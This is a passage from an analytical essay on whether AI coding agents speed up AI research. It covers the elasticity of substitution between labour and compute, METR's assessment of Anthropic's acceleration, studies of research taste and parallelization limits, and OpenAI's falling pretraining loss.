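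The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

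The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A reported horizon of one week could therefore be anything from about two working days to more than two weeks.

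Work inside companies seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based estimates are extrapolations from models' ECI scores, which may account for some of the difference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

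Unlike an expenditure horizon, a time horizon also doesn't fix a budget for reasoning or experiments, as METR points out. Two models with the same time horizon could therefore use very different amounts of compute. Nobody has yet published expenditure horizons for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. They are probably longer than those of the models METR tested, given that Fable 5 got much further than Opus 4.8 on the optimiser contest.

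Agents can change how research is done without replacing researchers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that automated engineering is already doing this. The failures in the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests don't contradict this, because those agents worked alone and had to supply the judgement as well as the code. In METR's fixed research task, people worked alongside the agents, and the newer model saved them a lot of time.

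The interviews about the speedrun suggest that coding agents would save more labour on some records than on others. For record 58, a contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas. Nearly all failed, but the one that worked made training 3.1% faster. An agent could have coded and tested many of those ideas at once while the contributor thought of more, which would have saved days of labour but used some extra GPU time. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of the 25 hours studying how the model behaved before having the idea, and wrote hardly any code. An agent that only does the engineering would have saved very little of that time.

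## Whether saved labour can replace computing power

A researcher using agents to write code can prepare thirty experiments in an afternoon, but running them still takes chips. If careful work can replace some of those experiments, better tools reduce the compute that each advance needs. Otherwise, the experiments wait for chips and much of the saved labour is wasted. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input replaces another.

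### The number that decides who gains

Lorries and drivers have an elasticity of substitution close to 0, because a delivery firm with ten of each gains nothing by hiring ten more drivers for the same shift. Gas and electric heating have a very high elasticity, because a house with both can be heated by either one alone. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. When it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

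The elasticity also describes how buyers respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company looking for the cheapest mix would use 1.4 times as much compute per employee if the elasticity is 0.5, twice as much if it is 1, and four times as much if it is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research:

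R = (w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the research effort that sets the pace of progress, L is labour, C is experiment compute, w is the weight on labour, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes R = L^w × C^(1−w).

Suppose two developers have the same amount of labour, but one has ten times as much compute. The smaller developer has one unit of labour and one unit of compute, and the two inputs have equal weight. A new tool then quadruples effective labour at both developers.

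With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C). Without the tool, the small developer's pace is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 and the large one's is 2 / (1 + 0.1) = 1.8. With it, the small developer's pace is 2 / (0.25 + 1) = 1.6 and the large one's is 2 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 5.7, which is 3.6 times the small developer's. The small developer keeps its old pace when 2 / (0.25 + 1/C) = 1, so it needs compute of C = 0.57. The same steps with the other two elasticities give the rest of the table.

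| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with equal weights | 2 / (1/L + 1/C) | √(L × C) | ((√L + √C) / 2)² |
| Small developer's pace, before and after | 1 and 1.6 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2.25 |
| Large developer's pace, before and after | 1.8 and 5.7 | 3.2 and 6.3 | 4.3 and 6.7 |
| Large developer's advantage, before and after | 1.8 and 3.6 times | 3.2 and 3.2 times | 4.3 and 3.0 times |
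| Compute the small developer needs to keep its old pace | 57% | 25% | none |

The same tool widens, narrows or doesn't change the gap between large and small developers, depending only on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When the two are poor substitutes, the gap widens because the large developer has more chips than its staff can use, and the tool lets them use more of those chips. When they are good substitutes, the gap narrows because the small developer can use the labour it saves in place of the chips it lacks.

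In all three cases, though, the small developer needs less compute for the same progress. Better tools can therefore reduce the compute needed for each advance while widening the large developers' lead.

The "none" in the last column comes from the formula and is impossible in practice, since nobody can develop AI without running anything. The example also ignores the compute that the tool itself uses, and it gives both developers the same staff. The result depends on compute per person. If the large developer also had ten times the staff, it would be ten times as fast both before and after the tool is introduced, whatever the elasticity.

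### How much weight labour deserves

Many forecasters assume an elasticity of about 1 and disagree about how much weight to give labour and compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the pace of research at roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If everyone at a company worked four times as fast at everything, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would go only about 1.75 times as fast, because Greenblatt attributes a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't provide.

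With these weights, a developer whose labour quadrupled could keep its old pace on 18% of its compute. Greenblatt also finds weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. The developer would need 4% of its compute if labour had the larger weight and 55% if compute did. Greenblatt doubts that labour had quadrupled, and guessed in April 2026 that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. At that speed, and with the original weights, the developer would need almost 60% of its compute.

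Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, give compute about two thirds of the weight. They reason that in a competitive market, a company's spending on an input reflects how much that input contributes, and they guess that OpenAI spends 59–75% of its research money on compute. With that weighting, a fourfold increase in labour would halve the compute needed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes furthest. It assumes, partly for simplicity, that progress in methods depends only on experiment compute, so coding tools would make no difference in its model.

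None of these weights affects the gap in the example, because with an elasticity of 1 the large developer's advantage stays the same whatever the tool does. Finding out whether tools widen or narrow that gap requires estimating the elasticity.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 combinations of company and year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the amount of compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that every company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption, the elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the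 price of compute.

Over that decade, the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by using more compute per employee. This increase was proportionally larger than the change in relative prices, which gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58. On this reading, labour and compute are good substitutes, and coding tools should help small developers catch up.

A researcher may care less about the number of operations than about the number of useful experiments. As the leading models grow, realistic tests of new methods have to grow too. Suppose operations become ten times cheaper while the largest training runs use a hundred times as many of them. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest run would then cost ten times as much as before.

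Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. If people were good substitutes for experiments, companies would have shifted spending towards people, but they spent more on compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for lorries and drivers.

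Even with error margins widened to allow for uncertain data, the raw-compute estimate stays above 1 and the frontier-experiment estimate stays below it. More precise data of the same kind might therefore not resolve the disagreement, which is about what to count.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the result if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed. The assumption is a bigger problem for the frontier-experiment estimate, because it fixes the number of such experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so part of the close fit is automatic.

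Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The raw-compute version has better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which both researchers helped write, calls these findings inconclusive.

The right measure may also differ between developers. A leading company needs to know whether a method works at the largest scale, and some innovations help only at that scale. A smaller company trying to reach last year's level of capability can test at a scale that gets cheaper every year, so raw compute may be the better measure for it. If so, labour would replace compute more easily for developers who are catching up than for those in the lead.

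Modellers have no reliable estimate for AI, so they use estimates from other industries. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between research tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on studies of how well machines replace workers. The paper uses 0.61. If that figure also applied to labour and experiment compute in the example with two developers, the tool would widen the large developer's advantage from 2.1 times to 3.4 times.

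### Why factory data may mislead

Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that figures from factories overstate how tightly compute limits AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without any more chips. Whether this could happen depends on how much unlimited labour could speed up research with a fixed amount of compute.

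Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace, however much labour is added. In the example, with an elasticity of 0.5, the small developer's pace is 2 / (1/L + 1), which stays below 2 however large L becomes. Davidson calculates the ceiling for several elasticities, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
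| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

A study of US manufacturing puts the elasticity at about 0.7, which would cap AI research at roughly six times its present speed. Davidson finds any cap below ten times implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, optimise every part of the software and look for ideas that work in small tests. Manufacturers have few comparable options. Davidson's view is a judgement, formed partly in conversation with AI researchers, and someone who expects a low cap could disagree.

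Some of Davidson's other reasons are easier to check. In factory studies, the ratio of workers to machines typically changes by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. These studies measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because a factory that gets more workers eventually reorganises to make use of them. Experiments also need less computing power as methods improve, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

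Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, labour could speed up research a lot, but saving labour would not help small developers catch up with large ones. At 0.83, the tool in the example slightly widens the large developer's advantage, from 2.8 to 3.2 times. The gap narrows only if the elasticity is above 1, and the only such value discussed here is Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate.

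One reply to Davidson's post uses the history of AI to argue against low elasticities. Over about thirteen years, compute for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold, while frontier research labour grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, and extra chips should be almost worthless. If the two were balanced at the start and the elasticity was 0.7, companies would by now be within about 5% of the fastest pace that unlimited compute could give them. But companies keep buying chips, and their researchers keep asking for more.

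The argument depends on compute and labour having started in balance. If compute was very scarce at the start, its later growth may only have relieved the shortage. But extra researchers would then have achieved almost nothing in the early years, which is hard to believe, according to the reply.

The objection is also weaker if what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less than raw compute. According to Davidson, the number of such experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Yet progress didn't slow, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near 0, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments.

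### Getting more from each experiment

These formulas leave out how labour replaces compute in practice. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current and former researchers at leading AI companies about this in March 2024. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with thirty AI copies, each with the same skills but thinking thirty times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, its usual growth in compute, and enough extra chips to run the copies.

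Most of the five thought the time that experiments take to run would become the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Their guesses for the overall speed-up were very uncertain and ranged from 2 to 20 times. By comparison, Greenblatt's formula predicts that research would be 42 times as fast with 900 times the labour, though Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

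The researchers also described several ways to learn more from the same chips, including running smaller experiments. These are often limited mainly by the time needed to write the code, so a team that can write it faster can run many more of them. However, the results may not carry over to large models. One researcher cited training on human feedback, which works well on large language models but might not have improved GPT-2.

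Stopping bad experiments early could also save a lot of compute. An agent can watch a run while researchers sleep or are in meetings. In a hypothetical project of forty equally long experiments, suppose thirty look hopeless after a quarter of their running time. Stopping them then saves 56% of the project's compute. But some methods start slowly and do well later, so an agent that stops runs too soon may stop the one that would have worked.

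Bugs also waste compute, especially in reinforcement learning, where code tends to contain more of them. Fixing them saves less compute on the largest runs, because companies test their code at a small scale first. One researcher thought people waste more compute when they misunderstand a question and run an experiment, then realise afterwards that it could not have answered the question.

The five disagreed most about how much compute choosing experiments better would save. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that better planning could find many more like them. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought the difficulty was validation, because AI systems can easily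 produce many ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Measuring better choices

Two years after those interviews, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured in *TasteVal* how much compute a better choice of experiments saves. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt had one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

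The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, the model would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. In METR's speedrun, by contrast, an agent used about ten times as much compute as a person. The models are newer than METR's, but the conditions also differ. METR's agents had 32 GPUs constantly available, while a model with a single GPU has to choose what to run next.

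Extra thinking may also have saved some compute. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran instead of waiting. It began predicting results and writing down conditions for stopping a run. It used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the total cost was 53% higher, and the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

At this scale, the saving in GPU time is worth little money. Jaffe and Sherburn price GPU time at $2.50 an hour, so the 23 hours that Opus 5.5 saved would cost about $57. The average attempt by a model cost $282, mostly for running the model, while an expert's attempt cost far more, at $9,123, mainly in wages.

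Paying for the model's reasoning also becomes more worthwhile as experiments get more expensive. If each test cost a hundred times as much, the same improvement would save $5,700, while the cost of the model's reasoning might hardly change. Developers with the most expensive experiments would save the most, provided that models choose as well in large experiments as in small ones.

That is uncertain, because the problems were unusually convenient. Each came with a quick, reliable score, and none needed more than one GPU. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That is worse than the best expert, though the expert had seen the scores. Unlike the strongest experts, models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 final solutions and found no truly new component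 in any of them, so the test shows more about combining and tuning known methods than about inventing new ones.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a research agent much faster GPUs on eight projects. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers went from 4.51 to 4.26. The small drop probably means little, but there was no sign that more compute helped. The agent's experiments were badly designed, and faster chips didn't make them better. When a team lacks judgement more than compute, a tool with better judgement would be worth more than a larger compute budget.

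### Work that can't run in parallel

AI provides labour mostly as many copies working at once. Adding copies, like hiring more people, achieves less than making the same people faster, so Greenblatt treats the number of workers and their speed separately.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI system used about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

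Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can't absorb workers in such numbers. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many cars, but two research teams that discover the same method have still discovered only one method. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different pieces and combine the results.

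Some steps also have to happen in order. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each designed from the results of the one before, and each takes two days to run. The project takes at least twenty days. Faster chips would shorten it, as would a way to learn the same things from five experiments, but adding more agents of the same kind would not.

Coordination is another limit. Agents have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. AI has some advantages, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. But copies tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

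Trammell expects better tools for dividing and combining work to raise these limits, as software for managing teams of agents already does. Nobody has measured whether such tools are improving as fast as the number of agents is growing. If they are, the limits may never matter. If they are improving more slowly, progress could still accelerate, but less than standard models predict.

These limits most affect the competitive position of the developer with the most agents. If only a thousand agents can usefully work on a problem, a company with a hundred thousand has no advantage on that problem over a rival with a thousand. The larger company can still work on a hundred problems at once and spend more on coordination tools and faster chips.

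### How to find out

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and patchy historical data, and that experiments are now more worthwhile. One of their proposals is to assign compute budgets to research teams at random and measure how much each team discovers. It is hard to isolate the effect of compute from companies' past choices, because a company that buys more chips usually changes many other things too.

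Varying the amount of labour as well would allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. In the example with two developers, when the elasticity was 0.5, quadrupling labour made the small developer 1.6 times as fast and the large one 3.1 times as fast. With an elasticity of 2, the small developer became 2.25 times as fast and the large one 1.5 times. A trial could therefore check whether better coding tools help teams with plenty of compute more than teams with little. Agents would make such a trial cheaper, since researchers can start or stop as many as they need.

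Trammell proposes a related test of the limits on parallel work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time, then look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Fixing the time helps separate this effect from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

Ho and Whitfill list two other questions, about scale and data. Researchers could test a range of new methods on small models and then on larger ones to see how often results on the small models predict results on the larger ones. If they usually do, developers need fewer large experiments, and the raw-compute version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis becomes more believable. Controlled experiments could also show how much recent progress came from better data instead of better algorithms.

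Companies could help without running any trials by publishing how much compute they use for experiments and how many of their staff are researchers or engineers, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends. These figures would replace some of the guesses behind the existing estimates. The section "Whether progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, and why" covers some indirect evidence from Anthropic's recent record.

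Results from small-scale trials may still not hold for the largest models. As Ho and Whitfill point out, testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

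## Whether progress at Anthropic and OpenAI has sped up, and why

If coding agents save a lot of labour, and that labour can make up for scarce chips, the companies that use agents most should be improving their models faster than before. Records from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies have sped up, but the reason is less clear. A company also speeds up if it hires more researchers, gives them more chips for experiments or makes one large discovery, and these causes have different effects on how much compute and labour each advance needs.

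### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

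METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

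The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which Brinsa says covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look larger than it is.

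The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Part of the apparent acceleration may have been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite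 well, which would make the lasting acceleration smaller than METR's main figure.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the team said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The judgement is based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't check how METR weighed it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

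Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that document that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

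### How much of it METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution.

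The 80% figure is a tentative guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, which fits METR's view that other factors were important early on.

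METR also found that AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the core steps of training a model. Researchers did report some "signs of life", which hint that AI may soon be able to do more. If METR's guess is right, most of AI's effect for now comes from helping people, as in the trials and surveys of labour uplift.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double a company's progress. The answer is much more than twofold:

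1. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. Finding better methods takes experiment compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers therefore need 4 to 9 times as much labour.
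3. A company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about tenfold.

For the first step, suppose growth in training compute used to provide a third of progress and better methods the other two thirds. If compute's contribution stays the same, methods have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before to double the total pace, going from two thirds of the old total to five thirds.

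For the third step, suppose that keeping up the old pace took 1.5 times as much labour each year as the year before. After a year at double speed, the company has used up two years' worth of ideas but added only one year's worth of staff. AI has to provide the missing factor of 1.5, so the range of 4 to 9 becomes 6 to 13.5.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for several possible accelerations, again assuming that training compute used to provide a third of progress.

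| Overall progress compared with before | Growth in algorithmic efficiency compared with before | Labour uplift needed, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If the 1.4-fold estimate is closer to the truth, AI could explain all of the acceleration with a labour uplift of less than three. Even if progress did double, the labour uplift needed would fall from 6.3 to 4.8 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration.

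Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported, but both figures are uncertain. According to Brinsa, the staff figure comes from emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra says the necessary uplift could be substantially more or less than tenfold.

### Whether experiment compute grew too

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute did not start growing faster. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether this is true, because a company can run many more experiments without using more compute to train the models it releases.

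Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong reason to increase its experiment compute. When AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, chips to run them become more valuable, so the company should want more of both. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain and compute for 45%. Dividing the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in these proportions assigns 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

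The same change would greatly reduce Cotra's estimate. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find better methods 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Greenblatt's formula, they would need 5.3 times as much labour if experiment compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.5 times as much if compute grew along with labour.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. But a company may be unable to get chips quickly, have to pay more for each additional one, or need them to serve customers. If labour rose tenfold but experiment compute only doubled, labour would account for about 80% of their combined effect. Anthropic's operating expenses rose sharply between the second and third quarters of 2026, but those expenses include the cost of serving customers.

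If researchers could not have used the extra chips without AI, AI is indirectly responsible for the whole gain, and METR may have counted it that way. This could be acceptable for judging whether AI made progress faster, but judging whether an advance takes less compute requires knowing how much compute the company added.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Knowing that split might have helped in estimating experiment compute, though it would not have isolated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three measures, including compute allocation, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Regular reports could show whether growth in experiment compute sped up during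 the year, which a single snapshot can't.

### What the acceleration implies about compute limits

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up. Davidson thinks this counts against the most extreme view of compute limits, on which extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too.

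With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the simple formula allows at most a twofold speed-up from extra labour, so on its own it could not produce the 2.5-fold faster discovery of methods in Cotra's first step. An elasticity of 0.67 allows up to a fourfold speed-up, so a doubling of overall progress gives little reason to rule out that value. Davidson similarly says that the report doesn't test moderate views, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace.

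The record also can't show how fast methods would improve if training runs stopped growing. Some algorithms might work only at scales developers have not yet reached, so progress could slow a lot without larger runs. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson therefore treats METR's view as only slight evidence that labour can get around limits on compute.

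Even that minor update depends on how much experiment compute grew. If Tadepalli is right that it grew along with labour, Anthropic never tested what labour can do with a fixed number of chips, and the doubling could have happened even if the elasticity is very low.

### A late gain from reinforcement learning

Another possibility is that Anthropic benefited from a discovery later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI notes that the faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index from April 2024 began at roughly the time when reasoning models arrived and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company.

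The 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI, whose models improved about twice as fast from then on, overtook the others and set the industry's record. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, on ordinary ECI scores as well as on AECI. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models might now be improving at about four times their original pace. Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled only once. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so after OpenAI's.

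This would explain a lasting change of pace as well as a jump. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, and that the best fit used one trend for reasoning models and another for other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why Anthropic was so late. If the rumour that Anthropic quickly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method is true, the company didn't lack the idea, and the delay must have come from learning to use it at scale. METR was also well placed to notice such a change, since a passage quoted by Mowshowitz says it had seen metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and the training compute for each. METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but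 its reasons are redacted.

Both explanations can be partly true. Reinforcement learning may account for much of the change in late 2025, when METR also thinks other factors were important. AI assistance may account for more of the change by late 2026. Further data may help separate the two. A late gain from reinforcement learning would probably leave progress at its new, steady pace, while a growing contribution from AI should speed it up further, unless new ideas become hard enough to find to cancel the effect. The rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 is too small to show which is happening.

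Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role has to explain the faster progress some other way. If growth in hiring and experiment compute did not speed up much either, each advance must have started to take less labour and compute for reasons unrelated to coding tools.

### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

The forum user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI's published data count against METR's conclusion. If agents had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, a similar gain should appear at OpenAI, whose models and tools are not far behind. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

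The flat number of experiments suggests that most of the extra tokens went into something other than running more experiments. If the tokens took roughly ten times as much compute as before, agents used far more compute per experiment. Research could still be speeding up, because agents could be helping people choose better experiments or run larger ones.

A different OpenAI record shows an acceleration. On 22 November 2026, the company published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its base models on OpenAI's own code. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

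Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In the formula behind the Meek Models argument, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. If the gap starts at 1.0 and effective compute grows tenfold every year, the loss falls by 0.30 in the first year, 0.21 in the second and 0.15 in the third. For the loss to fall much faster, effective compute would have to grow much faster, through larger training runs, better methods or better data.

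AI assistance could have produced some of those better methods. But OpenAI's post says an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so it is weak evidence that one had begun by early 2026. The loss also measures how well models predict one company's code, so its falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that overall capability is improving seven times as fast.

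A competing explanation is that a backlog of research improvements and larger training runs arrived together. Developers train new large base models only occasionally. If a company puts this off, perhaps to concentrate on reinforcement learning, its next base model benefits from all the methods researchers found and all the chips the company added in the meantime. The loss then drops steeply even if research and chip purchases continued at a steady rate.

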